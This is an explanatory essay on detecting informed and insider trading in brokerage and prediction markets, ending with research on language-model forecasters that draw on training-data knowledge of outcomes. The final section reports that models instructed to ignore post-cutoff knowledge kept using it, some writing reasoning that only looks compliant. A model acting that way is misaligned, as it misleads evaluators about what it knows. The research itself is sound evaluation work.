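Regulation FD restricts what companies tell analysts, but an executive can still reveal information when he calls a broker to trade his own shares. Executives and directors may legally trade their company's stock under certain conditions, and in the United States they must report their trades publicly. Li, Mukherjee and Sen (2021), in *Inside brokers*, identified the broker each of these insiders used and examined whether that broker's analysts had an advantage in covering the insider's company.

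In a version of the paper by Li and colleagues (2017), after an executive traded through a broker, the broker's own analysts forecast the company's earnings 10–20% more accurately than other analysts. If other analysts missed earnings by an average of 10 cents a share, the broker's analysts would miss by 8 or 9 cents. Mutual funds affiliated with the broker also traded the company's stock more profitably than their peers.

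The advantage lasted well beyond the public disclosure of the executive's trade, so the broker must have known something that the disclosure left out. A public report of a sale might give its date, size and price, but not whether the executive wanted to sell a little each week to pay for a house or sell everything by Friday at any price. *Inside Brokers* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, identifies knowledge of the trading instruction as one source of the advantage. Mukherjee's university, HKUST (2022), adds that a broker might infer bad news from a client's tone of voice, or guess from an unexplained international call that an acquisition is going ahead.

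Talent is harder to rule out here than in the school-tie study, because a large broker may employ better analysts and also serve more executives. Comparing the same analyst's forecasts for companies whose executives do and don't use the broker helps, but an executive may have chosen that broker because its analyst already understood his company. The most useful comparison therefore follows one analyst's forecasts for one company before and after the executive opens an account or moves it elsewhere. If the analyst was just as accurate before the account existed, the account can't have caused the accuracy.

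In the 2016 results, the advantage was larger for small and opaque companies, and where analysts disagreed more about a company's future. Talent and private information could each explain this, because both are more useful when public information is poor. But the advantage was also larger after Regulation FD, which is difficult to explain by talent alone. The rule closed one route to private information, which would have made the remaining routes more valuable. It reduced the advantage of analysts with school ties and increased the advantage of analysts whose employer took executives' trading orders.

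Another approach is to measure talent directly and see how much of an analyst's accuracy is left to attribute to access. Dang, Foerster and colleagues (2021) took the accuracy of each analyst's earnings forecasts and adjusted it for experience, the complexity of the job, the analyst's broker, timing and luck. They treated the lasting differences that remained between analysts as talent, but accepted that there may be no perfect measure of it.

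Adjusting for the broker separates an analyst's talent from the effect of his employer, but not from the help of his personal contacts. If a finance director gives him hints for his entire career, they raise his accuracy in every year and are included in the estimate of his talent. The adjustment can also understate talent. If one broker hires only excellent analysts, it removes some of their real talent from the estimates. A change of access during an analyst's career is better evidence than any adjustment of this kind, because his talent probably stays much the same while his information changes.

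### Brokers who leak a client's sale

A broker can also profit from information that has nothing to do with a company's prospects. Suppose a fund needs cash quickly and must sell a large block of shares over several days. Its sales will push the price down, and the price will probably recover when they end. Someone who knows about the sale in advance can sell the same shares first and buy them back at a lower price. Other traders might learn of the sale from the press or detect it with a fast trading algorithm, but BloombergQuint's *Broker Leaks and Bitcoin Biases* points out that the seller's broker might tell them.

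Barbon, Di Maggio and colleagues (2019), in *Brokers and Order Flow Leakage*, used data on individual trades to look for brokers leaking information about clients' orders. They identified large liquidations by struggling funds that temporarily lowered prices, and the brokers who handled them. Those brokers' other clients were more likely to trade against the fund than to help it by buying the shares it was selling. Trading against the fund earned about 0.25% over ten days and raised the fund's cost of selling by 40%.

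An earlier working paper by Barbon and colleagues describes the pattern in more detail. The brokers' best clients sold their holdings of the same stocks at the start of the fire sale and bought them back as prices began to recover. The paper's estimate of their profit was at least 50 basis points, twice the published figure, so the size of the effect evidently depends on how it is measured.

These trades would look like excellent market timing to an investor choosing a fund. The manager sold before the price fell and bought near the bottom, but he may have known nothing about the company. He could no longer time trades this way if he moved to a broker that kept its clients' orders secret.

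A broker's best clients trade a lot, pay large commissions and may be skilled enough to recognise a fire sale from the price alone, so skill and access to leaks are likely to go together. But a fund has this access only when its own broker handles the sale, so a fund that relies on leaks should do well only in those sales. One that can read prices should also do well in sales that go through other brokers. Barbon and colleagues present their results only as evidence that leaks play a role in making fire sales worse.

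Employees can also use what they see at work for themselves. *The Other Insiders* (Berkman, Koch and colleagues, 2023) found that brokers, analysts and fund managers outperformed retail investors over periods of up to a month when they traded for themselves. Employees' personal accounts are usually private, but Finland requires employees of financial intermediaries to disclose their own stock trades, according to an early version of the paper.

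Professionals should be able to beat amateurs honestly, so the comparison by itself is weak evidence of misconduct. It is more suspicious that their returns were particularly high when they traded just before earnings announcements, changes in analysts' recommendations and large price movements. Berkman and colleagues also found signs of profitable front-running (trading ahead of a client's order) around large trades by mutual funds and trades by corporate insiders. A professional who is good at valuing companies might well buy before good news, but has no honest way of knowing that a client is about to place a large order.

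### The KPMG bets

An auditor has much more direct information about the outcome than a broker guessing at an executive's motives. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, sees its clients' results before the public does. Polymarket lets people bet on those results through contracts that, according to Gomez Cram, Guo and colleagues, pay one dollar if a company's earnings exceed the analyst consensus.

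In September 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on suspicious bets by 19 linked accounts. According to InternetUA's report on the story, *Ставки на Polymarket принесли азартному гравцю $22 тис* (2026), the accounts won 41 of 42 bets on the earnings of 18 companies that KPMG audits, including Wells Fargo, Home Depot and DoorDash, and made about $22,000. Money moved repeatedly between the accounts, which suggests that one person or group controlled them. The same accounts did much less well on companies with other auditors.

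The report also said that US authorities were preparing to charge a KPMG employee with using inside information. Some headlines combined the two stories, but nobody has publicly established that the employee was connected to the accounts. The Stochastic Parrot's *Roughly $22,000 of Near-Perfect Earnings Bets on KPMG's Audit Clients* (2026), an automated digest of news coverage, notes that the inquiry reported in August concerned one company and named no betting platform. It found no charge against any KPMG employee by 13 September. The prosecutions and settlements that KJZZ's *Kalshi taps former FBI agent to fight against money laundering* (2026) listed on 9 October don't include a KPMG case either. KPMG says it has zero tolerance for trading on clients' non-public information, and Polymarket says it is cooperating with law enforcement, according to OBOZ.UA's *Ставки на Polymarket принесли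 азартному игроку $22 тыс*.

The number of wins is less impressive than it looks, because companies usually beat the consensus, about 81% of the time according to figures in JBizNews' *Anonymous Polymarket Bettors Predict Earnings Better Than Wall Street*. If someone backed every company to beat, and all 42 bets were independent, the chance of winning at least 41 would be about 1 in 640. But the bets may not be independent, since several linked accounts can bet on the same announcement and win or lose together. The blockchain analysis firm Bitquery counted markets instead of bets, and found that the bettors had won 19 of 21. Someone with no private information would do at least that well about one time in five by backing every company to beat.

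The prices are better evidence, because a bettor who pays 95 cents for a contract must win 95% of the time to break even. The bettors beat the market's prices only on KPMG's clients. The Stochastic Parrot reports Bitquery's comparison with clients of the other three large accounting firms, where the same bettors paid an average of 75 cents. Those prices implied 11.3 wins in 15 markets, and the bettors won 11.

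The studies of analysts use the same method. A bettor who was simply good at predicting earnings should also have done somewhat better than the market prices on companies with other auditors, unless he specialised in a group of companies for a reason unrelated to KPMG. But fifteen markets are too few to rule out modest skill. People may also have noticed these accounts because they had won on KPMG's clients, in which case those wins would look remarkable whatever caused them. Bets made after people noticed the accounts would be a fairer test.

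*KPMG-Audited Companies are Trading Strangely on Polymarket*, a blog post by eventwaves, lists accounts that bet small amounts on most companies and large amounts on KPMG's clients. The market's odds flipped completely the night before Wells Fargo announced its earnings. But some of the accounts also made large or successful bets on companies that KPMG doesn't audit, and the blogger says he isn't alleging wrongdoing.

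He had found the accounts while trying to build a model that could beat Polymarket's earnings odds. His forecasts were usually close to the market's, but occasionally they differed by more than 60 percentage points, and in those cases he was always wrong. If insiders had moved the odds, an honest forecaster would look incompetent by comparison because the odds already reflected the answer. An evaluator who uses a market as a benchmark should therefore check whether any of its traders had access to the outcomes.

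Researchers at London Business School and Yale found that earnings markets were more accurate for clients of one accounting firm than for companies with other auditors, JBizNews reports. This finding depends less on the choice of accounts. The researchers declined to name the firm, so the result isn't evidence against KPMG. The firm's clients may also have unusually predictable earnings, which one could check by seeing whether ordinary analysts also forecast them more accurately.

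### Where the law draws the line

US law doesn't prohibit knowing more than other people. An analyst may visit shops, study accounts and question managers, and Regulation FD makes the company responsible for publishing any important information it gives him. National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* explains that for bets on events, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, relies on Rule 180.1, a ban on deceptive conduct modelled on the SEC's anti-fraud rule. Under the misappropriation theory, a person commits fraud by trading on confidential information in breach of a duty of trust to its source, such as an employer or a client. An auditor who bet on a client's unpublished earnings would closely fit this description. Betting on one's own plans is not insider trading under this theory if it breaches no such duty, although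 it may break other rules.

In the case of a soldier accused of betting on a secret military operation, the federal district court in Manhattan ruled on 26 October 2026 that the commodities law covers this kind of insider trading. According to The Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026), the court left for trial whether the contracts he bought are "swaps", a type of derivative that the law covers. A defendant who misused a client's secrets could therefore still argue that this law doesn't apply to his bets.

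## Detecting insiders in prediction market records

A contract on a prediction market pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so 30 cents is a fair price only if the event has a 30% chance. Traders buy if they think the chance is higher and sell if they think it is lower, and the price at which buying and selling balance serves as the market's probability.

Each purchase in a prediction market is a forecast that the event is more likely than the price implies. Polymarket records the time, price and size of each trade on a public blockchain, and traders can't backdate, edit or delete these records. A trader's history is a better track record than most analysts have, except that he can open several accounts and show people only the best one. The prices, stakes and times can also expose an insider who would look honest if the record showed only his forecasts and the outcomes.

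### Luck among 1.72 million accounts

In *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, Nechepurenko (2026) compares several methods of detecting informed traders, including one that Gomez Cram and colleagues applied to 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. With so many accounts, some can have perfect records by luck. If every account made ten independent bets at even odds, about 1,680 would win all ten by chance. With 23 such bets each, the expected number with perfect records falls to about 0.2.

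Many real records are much shorter. In a 2026 study by Joshua Della Vedova that LeCompte summarises, 114,861 accounts had made one trade and another 421,983 had made between two and nine. Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* describes an Israeli case about military secrets in which the suspicious account placed only seven bets. If 1.72 million accounts each placed seven bets at even odds, about 13,400 would win all seven by luck.

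The price of each bet matters as much as the number of bets. If prices are accurate and the bets are independent, an ignorant trader's chance of winning them all is the product of the prices he paid. The table gives the expected number of perfect records among 1.72 million ignorant traders.

| Price of each contract | 5 bets | 10 bets | 23 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 cents | 1.33 million | 1.03 million | 529,000 |
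| 70 cents | 289,000 | 48,600 | 470 |
| 50 cents | 53,800 | 1,680 | 0.2 |
| 10 cents | 17 | 0.0002 | practically none |

A trader who buys near-certainties can win for months without foresight. Hammerhead Intelligence describes an account, anoin123, that kept betting against American strikes on Iran as one deadline after another passed. By mid-February 2026 it had made more than $2 million. The strikes came on 28 February, and the account lost $6.5 million in one session. A high hit rate also doesn't imply a profit. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, Della Vedova found that more accurate traders were not more profitable, because they usually bought when the price already reflected the news.

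Wins on low-priced contracts are stronger evidence of insider trading. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) cites a study of more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts in which low-priced contracts won less often than their prices implied. By contrast, *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, 2026) reports that longshot bets in military markets won 52% of the time. That rate is suspicious, but one surprise attack can settle dozens of contracts at once, so the bets are far from independent.

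The timing of a bet adds information that its price doesn't contain. An account called Magamyman first bet on the February strike 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market gave it a 17% chance. Suppose that one buyer in 1,000 is an insider, and that insiders place half their bets in the last two hours before the news, while everyone else's are spread evenly over ten days. A bet in those two hours is then 60 times as likely to come from an insider, which raises the chance that the buyer is an insider from 0.1% to about 6%. If the buyer paid 17 cents and won, the chance rises to 26%. If the same buyer does this again on an unrelated event, it exceeds 99%. The assumptions about insiders and timing are invented, and ordinary traders also bet more as a deadline approaches, but the example shows why two such wins are stronger evidence than one.

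### Scoring suspicious bets

Mitts and Ofir's *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (2026) looked for this kind of pattern in more than 93,000 Polymarket markets and nearly 50,000 wallets, from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each wallet separately in each market, because an insider may have inside information about only one event. The score combines five criteria, each of which also flags some innocent traders.

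| Criterion | What it measures | Who else scores highly |
|---|---|---|
| Size compared with other traders | whether the bet is large for that market | wealthy gamblers |
| Size compared with the trader's own history | whether he usually bets less | someone with one strong opinion |
| Profitability | how much the bet earned | anyone who was lucky |
| Timing | how soon before the event he bet | people following a story as it develops |
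| Direction | whether he bet only on one side | most casual bettors |

The screen flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs, which won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in anomalous profit. Mitts and Ofir say the profit figure is almost certainly a lower bound, because they counted only purchases and excluded positions under $500. The average profit was about $680 per pair, so most of the flagged bets were probably much less profitable than the famous cases.

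The win rate is hard to interpret because profitability is one of the five criteria, so the screen would pick out winners even if nobody had inside information. Mitts and Ofir also compared the win rate with randomly shuffled data and found it more than 60 standard deviations above chance. That comparison is fair only if the shuffled bets had to meet the same profitability criterion. With this many bets, even a small departure from chance amounts to many standard deviations. If ordinary bets won half the time, a win rate of 51% would be nine standard deviations above chance.

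The result could come from a mixture of people. If 40% of the flagged bets were certain winners and the rest were coin tosses, 70% would win. But 70% would also win if every bettor had found contracts that were worth 70 cents. In the Columbia Law School interview *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts calls the analysis "just a statistical screen". He also counts traders who built county-by-county models of the 2024 presidential election as informed. Their knowledge was private because they had done the work, and they are the skilled forecasters a client would want to find.

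### Tossing a coin for each event

Gomez Cram and colleagues tested whether traders had done better than chance over their whole history. As Nechepurenko describes the method, they kept each trade's event, market, size, price and time, but tossed a coin for each event to decide whether the account had bought or sold. They repeated this 10,000 times for each account. If fewer than 5% of the random versions did as well as the account's real record, they called the account a skilled winner.

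Only 3.14% of accounts passed the test for skill. Another 29% made money without passing, and these "lucky winners" took about 69% of the gains. Only 12% of the most profitable accounts were skilled, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the ‘Wisdom of Crowds’ on Polymarket*. When the researchers split the events at random, 44% of the accounts that passed on one part passed again on the other, compared with roughly 10% in studies of mutual fund managers.

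The test can't identify someone who used an inside tip once. A single event has only two possible directions, so half of the random versions do as well as a winning bet, however large it was. An account with equal stakes needs at least five events to get below 5%, and with exactly five it must win them all. The main analysis requires ten events.

A trader who buys favourites can also pass the test by luck. Suppose he buys contracts at 95 cents on ten separate events. If the prices are exactly right, he has a 60% chance of winning all ten without any skill. If he does, reversing any of those bets would turn a gain of 5 cents into a loss of 5 cents, so only 1 in 1,024 random versions does as well as he did, and the test classifies him as highly skilled. He might well pass a second time, so some of the 44% may be habitual buyers of favourites rather than skilled forecasters.

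Even when the test correctly identifies a trader as skilled, it doesn't show where the skill comes from. Sports accounted for about 42% of the markets, and Nechepurenko points out that a bettor who reads basketball injury reports quickly can pass the same test as someone with military secrets. He recommends testing each category separately, although this leaves fewer events per trader and makes the results less certain.

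### Newcomers who bet once and leave

Gomez Cram and colleagues used a separate rule to find people with one good tip. It flags an account opened no more than seven days before an event, used only for that event, and abandoned once the event resolved. The account must also have traded at least $1,000 and made at least $1,000 in profit. The rule flagged 1,950 accounts, with a median profit of $2,758 and a mean of $15,013.

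These 1,950 accounts may have traded on non-public information, but nobody has checked how many did. One popular event alone could produce that many flags. If 4,000 new users each spent $1,000 on 50-cent contracts before an election and never came back, about 2,000 of them would double their money and meet every condition. Nechepurenko also mentions traders who open a new account for each event to protect their privacy, and people who open accounts to collect promotional bonuses.

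The flagged accounts' net buying strongly predicted final outcomes, but the rule's profit condition guarantees much of this, because an account that made $1,000 on an event has generally bet on the right side of it. A fair test of the rule would flag accounts before the outcome, without the profit condition, and then count how many won.

### Measuring how much of the answer was in the price

A market's price may also show that information leaked, even if nobody can say who traded on it. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, proposes a system for detecting informed trading while a market is still open. Its Information Leakage Score gives the share of a market's total price movement that happened before the news:

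score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (outcome − opening price).

If a contract opens at 20 cents, trades at 60 cents just before the news, and then pays a dollar, the score is 0.40/0.80 = 0.5. It is calculated the same way as the extraction weight w, with the opening price in place of the honest forecast.

The score can mislead because an honest forecast changes after the market opens. If analysts work out from public evidence that a regulator will approve a drug, the price rises before the announcement and the score is high even though nothing leaked. The opposite error, missing real insiders, occurs in contracts with a deadline, which make up most of the documented insider cases. Suppose a contract on an attack by 30 June opens at 40 cents. After weeks without an attack, honest traders would pay only 10 cents, but insiders push the price up to 25 cents before the attack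 happens. The score is (0.25 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = −0.25, which shows no sign of insider trading. Measured from the honest price of 10 cents, it would be +0.17.

The score also depends on when the analyst assumes the public learned of the event. For a contract on US forces entering Iran by 30 April 2026, the score was +0.113 when Nechepurenko took that time from news reports, and −0.331 when he set it at one hour before the platform settled the contract. News can spread on social media before any article appears, so honest traders who saw it there would raise the score.

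Nechepurenko (2026, *Information Leakage at Population Scale*) tried the deadline version of the score on 12,708 markets and could calculate it for only 88. For 12 of those, the score was stable when he changed the event time slightly. Of 32 markets connected with documented suspicions of insider trading, he could score only a contract on US approval of Bitcoin funds, which scored 0.012. The most common obstacle was vague wording. If a contract depends on whether a leader will be "out" or in "custody", people may disagree about when that happened, or whether it did. Correcting for the normal fall in price as a deadline approaches moved the typical score for one group of regulatory decisions from −0.21 to −0.02, but left another group's at about −0.8. The score can therefore be used to study a few well-defined contracts, but not yet to monitor a whole platform.

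### How an insider could avoid the screens

Each method relies on different evidence, so an insider who defeats one may still be visible to another.

| What the insider does | Five-criteria score | Coin-toss test | Newcomer rule | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits a large bet among new accounts | weaker, because each bet is smaller | misses him, because each account has one event | works unless each account makes under $1,000 | unaffected |
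| Adds losing bets on other events | still scores the winning market | works if the losses are small | misses him | unaffected |
| Keeps every stake small | misses bets under $500 | can work over many events | misses profits under $1,000 | misses him if the price hardly moves |

Some traders may already be losing bets on purpose to disguise their records. ForkLog describes nine linked accounts that made more than $2.4 million, almost entirely from bets on US military operations, with 98% accuracy. They had also placed small losing bets on strikes by 20 February, supposedly to avoid attention. Eight or nine tiny losses would do little to hide large profits from a test based on dollar amounts, but they make a simple list of wins and losses look more normal. Waisman, who described the accounts, said there was no evidence that their owners were American or in the military.

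The best defence against splitting trades across accounts is to link accounts that share a source of money or repeatedly trade together, and judge them as one. But an investigator who is free to choose which accounts to link can create an impressive record by grouping the winners.

### The soldier and the Maduro contracts

US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Prosecutors allege that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier who helped plan and carry out the raid, opened a Polymarket account on 26 December and placed 13 bets between 27 December and the evening of 2 January. They put his profit at about $409,881.

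The newcomer rule flags three accounts that bet on Maduro's removal, with a combined profit of $626,484. The coin-toss test classifies all three as lucky winners. One made $409,882, almost exactly the alleged profit, but Nechepurenko doesn't claim to have identified its owner. Another later placed a $4,000 bet in an unrelated market, which would exclude it under a strict reading of the newcomer rule. An insider could escape the rule with one such bet.

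The thirteen bets are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the same raid decided most of them. The account that matches the charges made its profit on about $34,000 of trading. If it held its contracts to the end, it paid an average of about 8 cents for each dollar they returned, so a buyer without inside information might have had roughly one chance in thirteen of winning. The case against Van Dyke rests much more on what he knew. According to The Legal 500, the indictment says he had signed an agreement to keep information about the operation secret. Mitts says investigators could trace him easily because he had used a personal email address, and that most informed traders would be much harder to identify.

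Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty to charges including commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. His lawyer told Good Morning America that he expected few disputes over the facts. The defence has instead contested whether the law applies, but in October the court refused to dismiss the charges. Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026) explains that Judge Margaret Garnett accepted military plans as "property" under wire fraud law because they were valuable to the military. An earlier appeal ruling had found that advance knowledge of Medicare payment rates was not property, because the information was regulatory. Someone who bet on a tip from a regulator's employee might therefore have a better defence to wire fraud than a soldier who bet on military plans.

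The court scheduled the trial for 7 December 2026. The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says* reports that Van Dyke planned to argue that soldiers commonly made such trades and didn't consider them improper. Garnett said that other people's conduct was irrelevant unless Van Dyke could show that he knew of it and had heard that it was legal. If soldiers did commonly make such trades, we can learn little from one prosecution about how many insiders the screens miss.

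### The engineer and the search rankings

Prosecutors say that Michele Spagnuolo, the Google engineer, bet on at least 23 contracts with "near-perfect accuracy". TecnoAndroid's *Polymarket, la difesa dell’ingegnere Google* reports that he staked about €2.4 million to make a profit of about €1 million, which implies an average price near 70 cents if nearly all the money was on winners. If 1.72 million traders without inside information had each bought 23 contracts at 70 cents, about 470 would have won them all. The same record would be very hard to explain by luck at even odds.

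The contracts were also not independent, because only one person can be Google's most searched. Someone who knows that name can collect many wins by betting against all the others. The low price and the timing of the alleged bet on the musician d4vd are stronger evidence than the number of wins.

The newcomer rule would miss him, since the alleged betting began weeks before Google published the rankings. The result of the coin-toss test would depend on whether the researchers counted the rankings as one event or several. Mitts and Ofir cite the Google bets as an example of suspicious trading, and their score is designed to detect large, profitable bets in one direction. The account's owner later changed its username, according to Dubach, but its trades remain on the blockchain.

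Spagnuolo faces charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. TecnoAndroid reports that he doesn't deny using internal data in his September motion to dismiss them. His lawyers argue that he was placing bets, that the commodities law doesn't cover bets, and that US courts have no jurisdiction over an Italian who traded from Zurich. They say that a law broad enough to cover these contracts would also cover a charity raffle. Van Dyke's lawyers made a similar argument, which the court left to be decided at his trial.

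### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

Macey and Enriques argue that prediction markets should generally welcome people with better information. A stock market helps companies raise money and households save, and insider trading can damage both functions. A prediction market mainly produces a probability, and traders who know more usually make it more accurate. Macey and Enriques would punish people who break a duty of confidence, but not everyone who trades on something the public doesn't know. They think a general ban would drive out the people who make prices useful.

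Gomez Cram's study of all Polymarket trading offers some evidence that the market's accuracy comes mainly from a small group of informed traders, most of whom may be skilled and honest. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, he reports that prediction markets correctly forecast 78% of companies' earnings results one day ahead, compared with 62% for analysts. That comparison may overstate the markets' skill, because companies usually beat the consensus, and someone who always predicted a beat might have done as well.

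The evidence about insiders themselves is weaker. Nechepurenko reports that net buying by the 1,950 flagged newcomers predicted the next price movement, but more trading by them did not significantly reduce pricing errors. Many of them may not be insiders, so this doesn't settle whether insiders make prices more accurate. A bet placed 71 minutes before an attack also improves the forecast for only 71 minutes. That could still be valuable to people in danger, and just as valuable to the soldiers waiting for the attack. ForkLog reports that civilians checked Polymarket during the strikes on Iran to decide whether to sleep in bunkers.

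Mitts and Ofir describe the $143 million as a transfer from ordinary traders to people with private information. Mitts adds that customers will avoid a platform if they think insiders use it. If they leave, honest forecasters have fewer people to trade with and less reason to do research. Insiders could therefore make the market as a whole less informative even while making individual prices more accurate. Nobody has yet measured the size of this effect on prediction markets.

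The two sides disagree mainly about who should look for bets made on stolen secrets. Mitts wants platforms to monitor their users and to bear some legal liability if they ignore repeated abuse. He and Ofir also want regulators to state explicitly that soldiers, officials and employees who bet on confidential information break the law even when the contracts are not securities. Macey and Enriques object that trading data can reveal an advantage but cannot show whether the trader breached a duty by obtaining or using it. A platform that banned everyone with suspiciously good results would remove some of its best forecasters along with the insiders.

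Macey and Enriques would instead restrict which contracts exchanges can list. They compare some bets to life insurance on a stranger, which courts refuse to enforce because it gives the holder a reason to want the stranger dead. They would bar contracts whose outcomes traders can influence, or that create a severe temptation to reveal secrets. Their rule would probably exclude a contract on a covert military operation, so no one would have to detect a soldier betting on his own raid.

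## Language models that learned the outcomes in training

A language model can have outcome access without an insider, because its training data may include news reports of the outcomes. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to forecast, as of 1 March, whether a regulator will approve a merger by the end of July. The regulator approved it in June, and the model's training data run to December. Even if the question itself never appeared in those data, they include articles from the autumn about the merged company's new name and the offices it closed, so the model will probably give the merger a high chance of approval.

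Zhang and Stadie call text written between the as-of date and the training cutoff "bridge" data. The approval determines the right answer and also affects what later articles say, so the articles contain information about the answer even if none of them mentions the regulator. An evaluator therefore can't rule out leakage by searching the training data for copies of the question. Statistical tests of whether a model has seen a particular text don't help much either. Zhang and Stadie cite research in which such tests did little better than chance on models trained at full scale. The tests also give only a yes-or-no result, while an evaluator comparing forecasters needs to know how much the leak improved the score.

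The simplest protection is to use only questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff, but this works only if the evaluator can trust the cutoff.

### Why stated cutoffs are unreliable

Developers publish training cutoffs to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that a model may contain information from after its stated cutoff. The date may cover only the bulk of the training text, and the examples of good answers that developers collect afterwards may contain newer information. Some developers, such as Mistral, have given no date for their models.

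Paleka and colleagues' best-known example comes from the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added an instruction that its cutoff was November 2023, it answered that the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November. Officials had announced the meeting only on 8 November, after the model's stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues say they can't confirm that this was leakage, because the press was already discussing a possible visit in October and the model could have guessed the date.

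A model can also get information about events after its training cutoff from the instructions that its developer adds to every conversation. The instructions for a version of Anthropic's Claude with a cutoff of November 2024 reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025.

If the developer doesn't change a model after releasing it, its training data can't contain anything from after the release date. An evaluator who uses the release date instead of the stated cutoff loses the questions that resolved between the two dates. Paleka and colleagues suggest a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff as a compromise. They also note that cutoffs have been moving closer to release dates, so the two approaches may soon be equivalent.

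### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Each new model has a later cutoff, so fewer resolved questions remain for testing it. Some researchers have therefore used older questions and told the model to forget everything after the as-of date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on nine models, using about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments (the paper gives both 470 and 477). Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest model cutoff, so any of the models could have learned the answers. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023.

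The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier score between the older and newer questions. Without it, the models appear to have scored about 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones, so the instruction left a gap of roughly 0.07. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage makes knowledge of elections and wars harder to suppress.

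Some failures were obvious. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100%, citing ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that happened after the date in the instruction. But an automated check of the models' written reasoning found no information from after that date in about 98% of cases. The check agreed with human reviewers on 94% of a sample of 36.

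| With the instruction to ignore later knowledge | Six ordinary models | Three models trained to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining gap, answering directly | 0.064 | 0.086 |
| Remaining gap, reasoning first | 0.067 | 0.097 |
| Reasoning with no later information | 98.2% | 98.8% |

The models trained to reason had the cleanest explanations and the largest gaps. Li and colleagues suggest that this training rewards both correct answers and reasoning that looks obedient, so the models learn to build an acceptable argument for an answer they already have. But the comparison is small, with six models against three. The six include two fairly small open models, and larger models may simply have memorized more.

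The 52% figure is also less exact than it looks. Even a model that followed its instructions perfectly would probably do worse on the newer questions, because they resolved at least two years after 1 January 2023 and most of the older ones resolved much sooner. To check whether the newer questions were harder, Li and colleagues looked at early forecasts from human users of Metaculus, who scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. These scores make it unlikely that difficulty explains the gap, but they don't rule out stale knowledge, since the human forecasters could read the latest news before answering either set.

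The change in each model's score around its own training cutoff is better evidence. GPT-5.1's Brier score got worse by about 0.13 around its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 around its cutoff in January 2025. A model that used only knowledge from before 2023 would not be expected to get worse at either date. The instruction to use only earlier knowledge clearly failed, but these quarterly averages can't separate the effect of remembered outcomes from that of ordinary news from the preceding months.

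Newer models have a similar problem in a different task. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families answer surveys as people who knew little about the subject. They paired each real item with a similar-looking invented one, such as psyllium husk, a food supplement, with "Psyllyer humb". When told that their character had never heard of a real item, the two models questioned about this denied knowing it every time. But in a separate test with the same instruction, the five models rated well-regarded real items 0.32 points higher than the invented ones on a seven-point scale. Part of the difference may be because real names look more plausible than invented ones, and rating a supplement is quite unlike forecasting. Still, the result gives evaluators little reason to think the problem has gone away.

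### Checking a model's reasons one at a time

If a model explains its forecast, an evaluator can look in the explanation for information from after the as-of date and estimate how much it affected the forecast. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) automate this in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*. Their method splits the explanation into single factual claims and finds the earliest date the public could have known each one, usually by searching for dated sources. A claim leaks if that date is later than the as-of date. The method treats vague dates cautiously, dating a claim about "2023" to 31 December 2023.

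The method then measures each claim's influence by showing the model different subsets of the claims and recording how its forecast changes. Suppose a model gives a merger a 50% chance with no claims. A claim about the regulator's earlier decisions raises this to 60%, a claim that the companies combined their offices in August raises it to 80%, and the two together raise it to 84%. The claim about earlier decisions adds 10 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, for an average of 7. The claim about offices adds 30 or 24, for an average of 27. A claim's average over all orders is its Shapley value. If only the claim about offices leaked, the leaked share of the reasoning is 27/34, or 79%. An explanation with 20 claims has about a million subsets, so the method tests only a sample of them.

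Zhang and colleagues applied this to 1,942 questions that resolved before three models' cutoffs and 827 that resolved afterwards. The models had no search tool and were instructed to respect the as-of date.

| Model | Leaked share, questions resolved before the cutoff | Leaked share, questions resolved after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

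The right-hand column should be zero. Its small nonzero values come from models inventing events and giving them later dates, so the method rarely produces false positives.

Average leakage can be low even when leakage on particular topics is high. Zhang and colleagues also asked Qwen3.5-35B to rank groups of five stocks by their returns over the six months from December 2019, when the COVID-19 pandemic upset reasonable forecasts. The model scored 0.704, where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect, with a leaked share of 26%. When the researchers had it review its reasoning and remove later information, the leaked share fell to 10% and the score to 0.602. The same review hardly changed its score on US Supreme Court cases (0.815 before and 0.813 after), where earlier decisions and legal arguments provide plenty of permitted evidence.

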